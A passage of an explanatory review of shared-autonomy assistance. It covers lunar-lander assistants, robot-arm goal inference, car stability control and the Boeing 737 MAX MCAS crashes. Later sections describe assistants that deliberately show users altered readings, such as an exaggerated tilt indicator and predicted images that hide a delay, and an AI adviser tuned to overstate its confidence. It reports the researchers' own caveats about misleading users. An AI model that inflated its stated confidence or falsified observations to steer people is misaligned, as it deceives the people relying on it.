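A slower lander is easier for anyone to fly, whatever they believe about gravity. At each step, the assistant aimed for the state that a slower game would have produced. It could not slow the game's clock and had only the player's six combinations of thrusters to choose from, but the one that comes closest to producing that state will often be one that opposes the craft's motion. The help therefore probably came in large part from the 30 per cent fall in speed.

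The study compared transfer only with no help, so it cannot separate the benefit of matching players' expectations from the benefit of slowing the craft down. A speed limiter that ignored the players' beliefs might have done nearly as well. The learned model cannot separate the two either, because a player who knows the physics perfectly but reacts slowly would also press the thrusters at times that suit a slower game. Reddy and colleagues raise the related possibility that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the full one takes too much mental effort.

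A second experiment by the same team, on an easier version of the same game, strengthens this doubt. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) built an assistant with no model of the user's beliefs. It also greatly increased successes and reduced crashes among 12 players, and switching between actions was again faster. Players complained that it stabilised the craft too aggressively and slowed the descent. The paper attributes the faster switching to the player and the assistant as a team, which suggests that some of the rise from 18 to 84 in the transfer study may also have been caused by the program. Better landings and faster switching are therefore weak evidence that players had the physics wrong. The rise in the score for intended actions is better evidence, though a craft that is easier to control might also produce it.

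### Overriding only the poor actions

The assistant in that second experiment, called a *copilot*, changes the user's action only when that action is bad enough. During training, it learns to estimate the value Q of each action from the state of the craft and the user's current input. The designers supply part of the reward, such as penalties for speed and tilt. The rest is a signal at the end of each attempt that indicates whether the landing succeeded. The copilot does not observe the landing site, but the user's key presses carry information about its location, which the copilot learns to use during training.

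The copilot scores each action by how much better it is than the worst one available. It discards every action that scores less than (1 − α) times the best score, then executes the remaining action most similar to the user's. The setting α ranges from 0 to 1, and higher values allow lower-scoring actions. For example, if the best action scores 10 and the user's scores 3, the copilot replaces the user's action when α is 0.6, because the cut-off is 4, but keeps it when α is 0.8, because the cut-off is 2. At α = 0 the copilot executes only actions with the best score, and at α = 1 it always executes the user's action.

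Tests with simulated pilots show that this kind of help doesn't depend on the user having false beliefs. One simulated pilot would have flown the lander almost optimally, but it was forced to repeat its previous action 85 per cent of the time, like a person with slow reactions. A copilot raised its rate of successful landings from 15 to 29 per cent and cut its crash rate from 75 to 19 per cent. The copilot alone succeeded on under 3 per cent of attempts, because it had no information about where to land.

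In one trial, four people had to land a real quadcopter on a pad with its camera pointing at a particular object. Assisted users tended to turn the camera towards the object first and then leave the flying to the copilot. This method suits tasks in which the user and the copilot each have information the other lacks. Reddy presents it in his thesis as an option for designers who don't know a user's biases or don't want to make assumptions about them.

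Transfer can change a good action if its model of the user is wrong, whereas the override rule would let that action through. However, the override rule requires someone to supply a reward. It also depends on comparing the values of different actions, which *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (2021) points out is difficult when the controls are continuous, as a joystick's are. *AvE* (2020) modifies the copilot's training to encourage *empowerment*, a measure of how much influence a person's actions have over what happens next. In the moving-point example, an assistant that brakes whatever the user presses may keep her safe, but it leaves her with almost no control.

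### Inferring where the user wants to go

A different tradition of shared autonomy tries to infer the user's goal and help her reach it. Many systems wait until they are confident about a single goal before helping. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues tested such a system in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), with people using a joystick-controlled robot arm to pick up a bite of food. The system helped only 31 per cent of the time, and took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to start.

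Their own method helps from the beginning. It keeps a probability for each possible goal g, updates these probabilities with every joystick movement, and picks the action that minimises

sum over goals g of P(g) × (expected remaining cost of reaching g after that action)

If several bites are on the plate and the user's choice is unclear, the arm can still turn the fork the right way and move towards all of them. Users finished faster and moved the joystick less than with the system that waited for their choice to become clear. They preferred the new method for eating, but had no clear preference in a simpler object-grasping task.

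The method assumes that the user has one fixed goal, and it responds slowly if she changes her mind. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024) shows that the assistant accumulates evidence without limit, so the delay has no upper bound. Suppose each of 20 joystick movements is twice as likely if she wants the apple as if she wants the bread. The odds in favour of the apple are then about a million to one, and she must make 20 equally clear movements towards the bread just to bring them back to even. The paper also finds that the assistance restricts what the user can do, whatever her input.

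Transfer keeps no such record. Each executed action depends only on the current state and input, so the system responds immediately when the pilot changes her mind. But she has to fly the whole way herself, whereas the feeding robot can continue with very little input. Goal inference is also vulnerable to the errors that transfer is meant to correct, since the pilot's overshoot can cause it to infer the wrong goal.

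### Asking users which control they prefer

An assistant can also ask people how they would like the controls to work. In *Learning User-Preferred Mappings for Intuitive Robot Control*, Li, Losey and colleagues (2020) had a robot arm make a movement and then asked the user which way she would push the joystick to produce it. The system used the answers to 7 to 30 such questions, depending on the task, to learn how to convert joystick movements into commands. It minimised the distance between where the user intended the arm to go and where the arm went. Transfer minimises nearly the same quantity, but it infers the intended state from mistakes instead of asking the user.

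So few answers cannot cover every position of the arm. Li and colleagues filled the gaps with three assumptions about what people find intuitive: pushing the joystick twice as far should move the arm twice as far, pushing the opposite way should undo a movement, and the same push should have similar effects in nearby positions. In simulation, adding any one of these assumptions made the system perform about twice as well as it did with the answers alone.

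Ten volunteers then used a two-axis joystick to make a seven-jointed robot arm move around an obstacle, pour from a cup, and fetch a cup and pour from it. With all three assumptions in place, they finished sooner, took shorter paths and spent less time undoing their own movements. When the system learned from their answers alone, some people got stuck because no joystick direction produced the movement they wanted.

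This approach avoids the problem of unreachable states because the robot asks only about movements it has just made. It works when the user knows what she wants and can show it. A pilot who misjudges momentum could point the joystick in the direction she wants to go, but her answer would not reveal that she expects the craft to stop when she releases the joystick. Momentum has no effect in the simulated version of the arm, because commands set the speed of the joints directly. The user in the moving-point example wrongly believed she had this kind of control.

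### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has focused on uncertainty about the user's goal and on how much control to leave her. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), an overview of the field, describes the basic trade-off, in which too little automation leaves the user with a heavy workload and too much can erode her sense of control.

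*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) trains the part of the system that infers the user's goal together with the part that decides how to help. The helping part receives the probabilities of all the goals, not just the most likely goal. In tests that ranged from moving a cursor to manipulating objects with a robotic arm, the advantage over earlier methods was greatest in complex tasks with ambiguous goals.

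Most goal-inference systems start from a fixed list of goals, which is unrealistic in a kitchen, where the user might want to do almost anything. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) lets the set of likely goals change with the situation. It tracks these goals with a *particle filter*, a method that keeps a set of guesses and gives more weight to those that fit the latest evidence. The user's input can still override the robot.

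*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) addresses the user's uncertainty about what the robot is trying to do. If a cup and a box of tissues lie in roughly the same direction, a user who feels the arm moving that way can't tell which one it is heading for, so she doesn't know whether to let go of the joystick. The proposed robot takes a less efficient path to make it clear which object it has inferred she wants. These systems still estimate what the user wants rather than what she believes about the machine's physics, but a robot whose movements reveal its guess would at least give her a chance to notice a mistake early.

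## Cars and aircraft made to respond as their operators expect

Two widely used systems alter what an operator's actions produce. Electronic stability control (ESC) brakes individual wheels so that a car turns as the driver's steering implies. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved part of the tail of the Boeing 737 MAX so that the airliner would handle in a familiar way. Unlike internal-to-real dynamics transfer, which learns what a particular operator believes, both systems use a response that engineers chose in advance for every driver or pilot. ESC has a very good safety record, while MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

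### How stability control works

Drivers learn from ordinary driving how sharply a car turns when they move the steering wheel, but the car responds differently on ice or in a sudden swerve. *Traffic Safety Facts*, from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes two ways of losing control. In oversteer, the rear wheels slide and the car rotates too far and spins out. In understeer, the front wheels slide and the car ploughs straight on.

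ESC measures the car's *yaw rate*, which is how fast the car rotates as seen from above, and compares it with the yaw rate that the driver's steering implies. To work out the second figure, engineers commonly use a simplified model that treats the car as a bicycle, with one front wheel and one rear wheel:

expected yaw rate = v × δ / (L + K × v²)

Here v is the car's speed, δ is the angle of the front wheels in radians, and L is the distance between the axles. K is a constant that describes how strongly the car tends to run wide as it goes faster. Suppose a car with L = 2.7 metres and K = 0.003 travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with its front wheels turned 3 degrees. The formula gives about 15 degrees per second.

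If the sensors show 25 degrees per second, the rear is sliding outwards, and the computer brakes the outside front wheel to counter the spin. If the sensors show only 8 degrees per second, the front is sliding, and the computer brakes the inside rear wheel to pull the nose into the bend. It may also reduce engine power. The computer repeats this measurement and correction many times a second. The legal definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) lists the same elements: separate braking of each wheel, continuous feedback, a measured yaw rate and a way to monitor the driver's steering.

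Like transfer, ESC compares an expected result with the real one and acts to reduce the difference. But ESC gets the expected result from a model of the car, so a driver who wrongly thinks her car turns twice as sharply as it does gets no extra help. ESC keeps the car close to its everyday behaviour, which most drivers have learned to expect.

ESC can do this only while the tyres grip. In a steady turn, the yaw rate cannot exceed μ × g / v, where μ measures grip (roughly 0.9 on dry tarmac and 0.3 on packed snow), g is the acceleration due to gravity and v is the car's speed. At 20 metres per second on snow, the limit is about 8 degrees per second, little more than half the rate the driver in the example is steering for. She is trying to follow a curve with a radius of about 75 metres, but the tightest curve the tyres can hold at that speed has a radius of about 136 metres. ESC can keep the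 car pointing along the wider curve and slow it a little, but the car will still leave the road if the bend is tighter than that.

### What the crash data show

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007) set out Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 126, the rule that required ESC in the United States. Since 1 September 2011, the standard has applied to all new cars, vans, pickups and other vehicles with a gross weight rating of up to 10,000 pounds. In the test, the car swerves one way and then the other. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) limits how fast the car may still be rotating one second after the steering ends. It also sets a minimum for responsiveness, so a manufacturer can't pass by building a car that hardly turns.

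When NHTSA made the rule, it forecast that ESC would cut single-vehicle crashes by 34 per cent for cars and 59 per cent for sport utility vehicles. In 2011 it evaluated actual crashes and found that ESC had reduced fatal crashes that began with a rollover by 56 per cent in cars and 74 per cent in light trucks and vans. Fatal impacts with fixed objects fell by 47 and 45 per cent respectively. The overall reduction in crashes for cars was 5 per cent and was not statistically significant, which is plausible because many crashes don't involve a loss of control.

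The agency's latest evaluation is *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (Webb, 2025). Webb started with 136 models that went from no ESC to standard ESC without other safety or body changes at the same time, and compared each model before and after the switch. The data came from a national sample of police-reported crashes between 2013 and 2015. She counted single-vehicle crashes in which the vehicle rolled over as the first event, or rolled after hitting something like a kerb or ditch. After adjusting for travel speed and vehicle type, she found that ESC reduced the risk of such a crash by 47.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16 to 67 per cent.

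The interval is wide, and Webb had to leave out about half of the vehicles because police had recorded no travel speed for them. The vehicles without ESC were also older, and her model did not adjust for age. Every vehicle in the data had crashed, so the study measures the share of crashes that were rollovers. This probably makes ESC look less effective than it is. If ESC also prevented some other crashes, rollovers would make up a larger share of those that remained.

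There is little evidence on whether drivers with ESC take more risks. NHTSA's evaluations count crashes and do not observe how people drive. A fall in crashes already includes the effect of any extra risk-taking, but Webb's adjustment for speed could hide some of the resulting harm if ESC had encouraged people to drive faster. Her unadjusted figures suggest that it did not, with about 12 rollovers per 1,000 crashed vehicles without ESC and 5 per 1,000 with it, a reduction of 58 per cent. The adjustment made this reduction smaller, so the crashed vehicles with ESC were probably travelling more slowly, if anything. This is weak evidence, because the speeds of crashed cars reveal little about how everyone else drives, and drivers could take other risks, such as setting out in snow.

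### Why Boeing added MCAS

The 737 MAX is a version of an airliner first certified in 1967. The fullest account of MCAS is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the committee report's main technical findings agree with those of the accident investigators and regulators it quotes.

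Boeing mounted the larger engines higher and further forward to fit them under the wings. This changed how the aircraft behaved at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. In one test manoeuvre, a tight, high-speed turn, pilots who pulled back on the control column felt its resistance slacken, although certification rules required a smooth transition. Boeing's solution was MCAS, which moved the *horizontal stabiliser*, the large adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor showed a high angle of attack.

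Official accounts describe the purpose of MCAS differently. The House Committee emphasises the rule on control forces. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of regulators from several countries, likewise describes MCAS as a way to change how the column felt. The *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, instead emphasises keeping the handling consistent with earlier 737s. This consistency mattered commercially because Boeing wanted existing 737 pilots to switch to the MAX with at most 16 hours of training and no simulator sessions.

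The accounts are compatible, since a column that gets steadily heavier would satisfy the rule and also feel familiar. But the evidence about training costs better explains why Boeing said so little about MCAS than why it built the system. In 2013 the MAX's chief engineer listed a change caused by MCAS among the threats to the training target. According to the minutes of a staff meeting a month later, emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". The staff agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing *speed trim system*, which also moves the stabiliser.

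Boeing denies hiding MCAS, and told the House Committee that its employees had repeatedly identified the system to the FAA by name and called it new. The committee accepts that the FAA received information about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this information was too fragmented, and went to groups too disconnected from each other, for the FAA's technical staff to easily see its implications.

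### One sensor and a stronger push

Boeing first designed MCAS to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, at high speeds and in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet. In March 2016, after test pilots had found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, the company extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A few hours after senior managers approved the change, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and training material. The FAA official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed. The House Committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, later said that the company wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft rather than details of its systems.

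The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between them. The sensors stick out of the aircraft, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. A CNN analysis cited by the committee found at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Six months later another asked what would happen if the reading were faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but in both crashes it kept operating.

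In its hazard assessment, Boeing did not rate a false activation as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. It assumed that pilots would treat it like a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already knew, and respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one Boeing pilot took about four seconds to respond, but another took more than ten, a result Boeing classed as "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but found no record of having shared any of them with the FAA. The joint review found no studies supporting the FAA's guidance on how fast pilots react, so the four-second figure also lacked good support.

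### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. One of its angle-of-attack sensors was wrong by 21 degrees, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*. MCAS responded to a danger that didn't exist and pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The false reading also made the control column shake, the usual warning of a stall, and corrupted the airspeed and altitude displays.

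The pilots did not know about MCAS, which made it harder to understand what the aircraft was doing. Indonesian investigators, quoted in The Phnom Penh Post, found that the flight manual and crew training "did not include information about MCAS". Pilots who saw the stabiliser move might have attributed this to the speed trim system, but MCAS moves the stabiliser faster. When they trimmed the nose back up, MCAS could reset and start again. In a simulator, investigators found that the control column became too heavy to move after two MCAS activations with no response from the pilot.

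Pilots could survive the fault without knowing about MCAS. The day before the crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, disabled the stabiliser trim and landed safely. But they did not report the fault fully, and the next crew didn't know about it. Molloy (2019) notes in *Lion Air Flight 610* that the investigators listed nine contributing factors. Maintenance was among the problems, since nobody had detected the badly calibrated sensor.

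Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, after another false reading had activated MCAS four times. Boeing had by then sent airlines a message describing MCAS, so the omission of MCAS from the manual explains the second crash less well than the first. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that in both crashes a failed sensor set off several alarms at once, and that Boeing had never tested how the combination would affect pilots' ability to pick the right procedure. The House Committee reports that the NTSB compared both fatal flights with the earlier Lion Air flight. The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

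### Comparing the two systems

The table compares ESC with MCAS as it was before the crashes.

| | ESC | MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator is told | A lamp warns of a fault, but drivers often don't notice an intervention | The flight manual and training did not mention it |
| How large an intervention can be | Tyre grip limits it, and it ends when the car follows the steering | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement each time, repeatedly |
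| Whether the operator can override it | Steering changes the target, and many cars have an off switch | Pilots had to carry out the runaway-stabiliser procedure |
| What happens when a sensor fails | After detecting the fault, the system warns the driver, who can still steer and brake | A false high reading pushed the nose down |
| Who benefits | The people in the car and other road users | Pilots got familiar handling, while Boeing and airlines avoided training costs |

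Webb notes that drivers, too, are often unaware that ESC has intervened. Lack of awareness alone therefore cannot explain the difference in safety. Drivers seldom need to know, because a car whose ESC has switched itself off is still an ordinary car. Boeing relied on pilots to correct MCAS if its sensor failed, which they could do reliably only if they could recognise the fault. Apart from any moral duty to inform the pilots, leaving MCAS out of their manual weakened the safeguard the design depended on.

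An undetected sensor fault could make ESC brake the wrong wheel, so regulators require it to detect faults. The test procedures in Transport Canada's *Electronic Stability Control Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) include one for malfunction detection. MCAS had no effective check of this kind. An FAA review (2020) listed its use of a single sensor and its repeated commands as separate safety issues.

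The two systems also differ in how they use the operator's input. ESC takes its target from the steering wheel, so a driver who steers the other way immediately changes what the system does. MCAS acted on the angle of attack and did not stop when the pilots pulled back on the control column to raise the nose, even though this was strong evidence that something was wrong.

Boeing had fitted an earlier, safer version of MCAS to a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. The House Committee reports that the tanker's MCAS used at least two sensors, had less power to push the nose down and could move the stabiliser only once per activation. Pilots could disengage it by pulling back on the control column. After the crashes, Boeing changed the MAX's version to use both angle-of-attack sensors and promised to put more information about the system in the manuals.

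## Changing what the user observes

An assistant can also leave the machine alone and change only what its user sees or hears. Reddy and colleagues (2020) call their method for doing this *assistive state estimation* (ASE). It picks the observation that should bring the user's belief closest to the assistant's own. The assistant shows this *synthetic observation* in place of the *ambient observation*, which is what the user would have seen without help. Depending on the task, a synthetic observation might be one true fact out of many, an altered instrument reading or a computer-generated picture.

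### How the assistant picks a display

At each moment the assistant solves

synthetic observation = the õ that minimises D( b(s) ‖ b_user(s | õ) )

Here b(s) is the assistant's own belief about the current state s, given every ambient observation so far. The term b_user(s | õ) is the belief it predicts the user will hold after seeing õ, and D is the KL divergence. The prediction has to take into account what the user has already seen, which is a history of synthetic observations, so the assistant keeps one record of what happened and another of what it showed. The full procedure is a loop:

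1. The assistant receives the ambient observation and updates its own belief.
2. It predicts the user's belief after each observation it could show her.
3. It shows her the one with the smallest divergence.
4. She updates her belief and acts, and the world changes.
5. After each attempt, the assistant refits its model of how she forms beliefs.

When the assistant is certain of the state, the divergence is simply −ln of the probability that the user gives to that state. Suppose a phone guides a blind user through a building by naming one nearby object at a time. She could be in any of 100 positions, all equally likely as far as she knows, and the phone's camera can see a plant, a sofa and a piano. The numbers here are illustrative:

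| Object named | Positions from which it is visible | Her probability for the true position | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 10 | 10% | 2.30 |
| Sofa | 2 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Piano, if she knows where it stands | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Piano, if she does not | 1 | 1% | 4.61 |

An assistant that wrongly assumes the user knows about the piano will name it, which tells her nothing. With a better model of her, it would name the sofa instead.

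Putting the assistant's belief first in the divergence matters when the assistant is unsure. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.7 to the kitchen and 0.3 to the hall. A message that leaves the user 99 per cent sure of the kitchen gives a divergence of 0.78, while one that leaves her undecided gives 0.08. The formula therefore penalises displays that make the user confident of something the assistant doubts.

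Like the formula for internal-to-real dynamics transfer, this one contains no reward. An assistant could instead pick whatever display would lead the user to the best action, as Bühler and Weisswange proposed in 2020, but it would have to know the reward while helping. With ASE, the assistant can help a pilot work out where her craft is without knowing whether she wants to land it, follow the herd or turn back. Judging displays by the beliefs they produce also limits how the assistant can influence her choices. A display that exaggerated a route's danger would score badly, even if the designers wanted her to avoid that route.

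The drawback is that the formula treats every fact about the state as equally important. If the user has mistaken one room for another, the divergence is the same whether the two rooms are adjacent or at opposite ends of the building. An assistant that can name only one object at a time may therefore use its turn to tell the user something that makes no difference to her.

### The exaggerated tilt indicator

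The lunar-lander experiment is the clearest case of a false reading that aims at a true belief. Reddy and colleagues blended the craft's body into the background, so players had to rely on a separate tilt indicator. The assistant could rotate the indicator and change nothing else. It assumed that a player turns the displayed tilt into a believed tilt by a logistic curve:

believed tilt = −π + 2π × σ(θ₀ + θ₁ × displayed tilt)

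Angles are in radians and run from −π to π, and σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The assistant fits θ₀ and θ₁ to each player. The number θ₀ shifts all of her readings to one side, and θ₁ sets how strongly her belief responds to the indicator.

Take θ₀ = 0 and θ₁ = 0.4 as an illustration. When the indicator shows 0.20 radians, or about 11 degrees, σ(0.08) is 0.520 and the player believes that the tilt is about 0.13. To make her believe 0.20, the assistant runs the curve backwards:

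displayed tilt = (ln(p / (1 − p)) − θ₀) / θ₁, where p = (true tilt + π) / 2π

For a true tilt of 0.20, p is 0.532 and ln(p / (1 − p)) is 0.127. Dividing by 0.4 gives a displayed tilt of about 0.32.

| True tilt | Her belief if the indicator is accurate | Tilt the assistant displays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.30 |

If the player in fact reads the indicator correctly, she will believe the displayed value of 0.32. Her error will then be 0.12, larger than the 0.07 error the assistant was trying to remove. She may fire the thruster for too long and tip the craft the other way.

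The logistic curve doesn't quite fit the bias the researchers had in mind. They supposed that players notice a severe tilt more easily than a slight one. With θ₀ = 0, however, the curve is steepest at zero, so it shrinks large tilts by a greater proportion than small ones. In the example, the player takes a slight tilt to be 63 per cent of its actual size, but a half-turn to be only 56 per cent. For the tilts that matter in the game, the assistant in effect multiplies the reading by about 1.6.

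The assistant may also learn little from the players' actions about how much they underestimate the tilt. It models good play as firing the right thruster when the tilt is positive and the left one when it is negative. Under this rule, a player who sees every angle as half its true size would fire the same thrusters as one who sees it correctly. The assistant can infer the size of her error from her key presses only if its model also allows for less reliable responses to small tilts.

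Twelve people (11 men and one woman, average age 25) made ten attempts without help and then ten with ASE. The lander tilted less with ASE, F(1,11) = 6.30, p < .05. This was the smallest F value of the three tasks that compared ASE with no help. On a scale from 1 to 7, the score for "I could tell when the lander was tilted" rose from 5.67 to 6.33, but players did not feel significantly more able to straighten the lander in time.

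Players always made their unassisted attempts first, because the assistant had to learn from them, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Reddy and colleagues respond that performance stayed roughly level through the unassisted attempts and improved sharply once assistance began. A second explanation is harder to rule out. A pointer that swings further is easier for anyone to read, even someone with no bias, and the study did not try a fixed magnification for every player. The improvement therefore supports exaggerating the indicator more than it supports the claim that players underestimate tilt.

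### Selecting true observations

The same 12 people did two tasks in which the assistant only chose which true observation to show. In one, they had to recognise handwritten digits in images of 28 rows of pixels. At each step a participant saw one more row and could change her guess. The assistant saw the whole image and picked the row it predicted would be most informative to her. It tended to begin near the middle, with rows that contained a lot of ink.

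Participants did much better with ASE than when the rows appeared from top to bottom, but only slightly better than when the rows appeared in random order. After adjustment for the digit and the share of the image already visible, 74.2 per cent of guesses were right with ASE and 71.7 per cent with random rows. The difference is statistically significant, but Reddy and colleagues say that the effect "was not substantial". Random rows are spread over the image and soon reveal most of a digit, so ASE could add little by choosing rows carefully.

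A better model of the user mattered more in the navigation task with the incomplete map. The map showed 52 objects, half of them unique and half existing in several places, and left out 26 others, all unique. Without help, participants often heard about objects that existed in several places. A "naive" assistant, which assumed everyone knew every object, often named unique objects that were missing from the map. The assistant that had learned to ignore those objects named only unique ones that participants could find.

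With the learned model, participants reached their goals significantly faster than without help, F(1,11) = 18.02, p < .01. They also rated its guidance more helpful, at 6.92 out of 7 compared with 6.00 without help. They rated the naive assistant 5.50, not significantly different from no help. Participants always used the learned assistant last in this task too, so practice may have contributed.

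The researchers could not measure participants' beliefs, so the paper acknowledges that better performance could come from more accurate beliefs or from some other feature of the assisted display. To measure beliefs directly, the researchers simulated a blind user on one floor of a scanned house. The floor contained 34 objects, and the user could be in any of 1,640 combinations of position and direction. The user could take in only one object per message, and the assistant had an exact model of how the user formed beliefs.

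| Messages | Reached the goal | Average steps (limit 100) | Average log-probability of the true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible object picked at random | 73% | 71 | −1.70 |
| Messages generated at random | 2% | 100 | −20.44 |
| ASE | 100% | 39 | −0.72 |

A log-probability of −1.70 corresponds to about 18 per cent and −0.72 to about 49 per cent. ASE named landmarks such as gym equipment, paintings and showers, while randomly picked objects were often walls or floors. The result confirms that the method can improve beliefs when the model of the user is exactly right, but it doesn't show how much of the human participants' improvement had the same cause.

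### Predicted images that hide a delay

In the driving task, participants steered a car in a video game seen from above, and the assistant replaced their view with its own pictures. The pictures alternated between being current for a quarter of a second and freezing on the last one for a quarter of a second. People could tell that the picture was freezing but steered as if it were current.

The assistant received the same delayed pictures as the user. During each freeze, it used the last real picture and the user's recent steering to predict where the car was now, then generated a picture of that prediction. It had learned to do this from recordings of random driving. Each participant drove with and without help, in balanced order, gaining points for covering new road and losing points for leaving the road. Scores were substantially higher with help, F(1,11) = 41.01, p < .001.

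| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 7 = strongly agree) | Unassisted | ASE |
|---|---|---|
| I was able to keep the car on the road | 1.67 | 3.75 |
| I could anticipate the consequences of my steering actions | 2.25 | 4.17 |
| I was often able to determine the car's current position | 3.50 | 4.75 |
| I could tell that the picture was sometimes delayed | 6.83 | 4.25 |
| The delay made it harder to perform the task | 6.58 | 4.83 |

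Reddy and colleagues conclude that the assistant's estimate of the state only has to be better than the user's, not perfect. In their simulations, with freezes of up to 20 steps, or about a second, simulated drivers did better with predicted pictures than with frozen ones. But their scores fell as the freezes grew longer, and stayed below those of drivers who saw the true current picture.

A predicted picture can also show a road that is not there. As the car moves forward during a freeze, new stretches of road come into view that the assistant has no picture of, so it has to draw what it expects. If it expects a straight road and the road bends, the user will see a straight road. The formula's penalty for false certainty does not prevent this, because the researchers reduced the assistant's belief to a single best guess to make the calculation manageable. Even without that simplification,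 a single sharp picture could not show two possible roads.

The fall in the score for noticing the delay, from 6.83 to 4.25, is a mixed result. Hiding the delay made steering easier, but a driver who sees a frozen picture knows it is old. A driver who can't tell a predicted picture from a real one has no reason to slow down when the prediction is least reliable, though in a game a wrong prediction only puts the car on the grass.

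### Raising an adviser's stated confidence

The confidence that an AI adviser displays is also an observation, which people use to decide how far to trust its advice. An adviser is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that advice given with 70 per cent confidence is right 70 per cent of the time. Engineers usually treat calibration as the goal. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked whether people might do better with an adviser that deliberately overstates its confidence.

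Participants answered 32 two-choice questions on one of four tasks: dating a painting, recognising a US city, spotting sarcasm or guessing from census data whether someone earned a high income. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their mark. The advice was really the average answer of an earlier group of people, which the researchers used instead of an AI model because it was appropriately less confident on hard questions. The advice was roughly calibrated. Participants knew it was about 80 per cent accurate overall, but never learned whether any particular answer was right.

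People made poor use of this advice, moving their mark only about half the time. They dated 64 per cent of the paintings correctly on their own and 76 per cent with a slightly noisy version of the advice, although the advice without the noise was right 90 per cent of the time.

From these data Vodrahalli and colleagues trained two small neural networks, one to predict whether a person would move her mark and the other to predict how far. They then looked for a way of changing the displayed confidence that would make the predicted final answers as accurate as possible. If the adviser's confidence in its answer is c, the change is

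displayed confidence = σ(α × ln(c / (1 − c)) + β)

With α = 1 and β = 0, the confidence shown to the user does not change. With α = 1 and β = 1, a confidence of 60 per cent becomes 80 per cent, 80 becomes 92, and the user never sees a confidence below 73 per cent. The recommended answer never changes. The best-fitting β was large, which suggests that people largely ignored advice below a certain level of confidence.

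The researchers scored the predicted answers by log loss, which on average is smallest when a person's final confidence matches how often she is right. The confidence adjustment is close to ASE because in both methods designers fit a model of how people read a display and then distort the display accordingly. But the confidence adjustment uses one curve for everybody, while the lander assistant fitted a curve to each player.

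The researchers tested the adjustment on new participants, 50 for each task, who saw either the original or the altered confidence. Accuracy and confidence in the right answer rose on nearly all the tasks. They repeated the test in the United Kingdom on two tasks, using the curve they had fitted to Americans. Final accuracy was higher by 8.5 percentage points for paintings, 1.7 for cities and 5.2 overall. The gain in accuracy across both countries combined was statistically significant (p = .009).

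The gain depends on the adviser being better than the person. The adjustment raises the confidence of both right and wrong advice, so people follow both more often. In simulations, the predicted gain in accuracy fell from 3.1 points when the advice was 85 per cent accurate to 0.7 points when it was 75 per cent accurate. The advice was more accurate than the average participant in all four tasks. An expert who knows more than her adviser could become less accurate, but Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts. They acknowledge that the altered figures can mislead users, and say that the method is not currently suitable for practical use.

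### Calibrating for each level of the user's confidence

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) gives another reason why calibrated advice can help less than expected. It proves that in some cases, a person who sensibly puts more trust in higher confidence values can never make the best decisions, even though the values are perfectly calibrated. This happens because ordinary calibration averages over everything the person knows and the AI doesn't.

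Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat each patient. Her own confidence that treatment will help is either low or high, and the AI displays either 40 or 60 per cent. The four combinations are equally common, and treatment really helps this share of patients:

| Doctor's own confidence | AI displays 40% | AI displays 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 30% |
| High | 20% | 90% |

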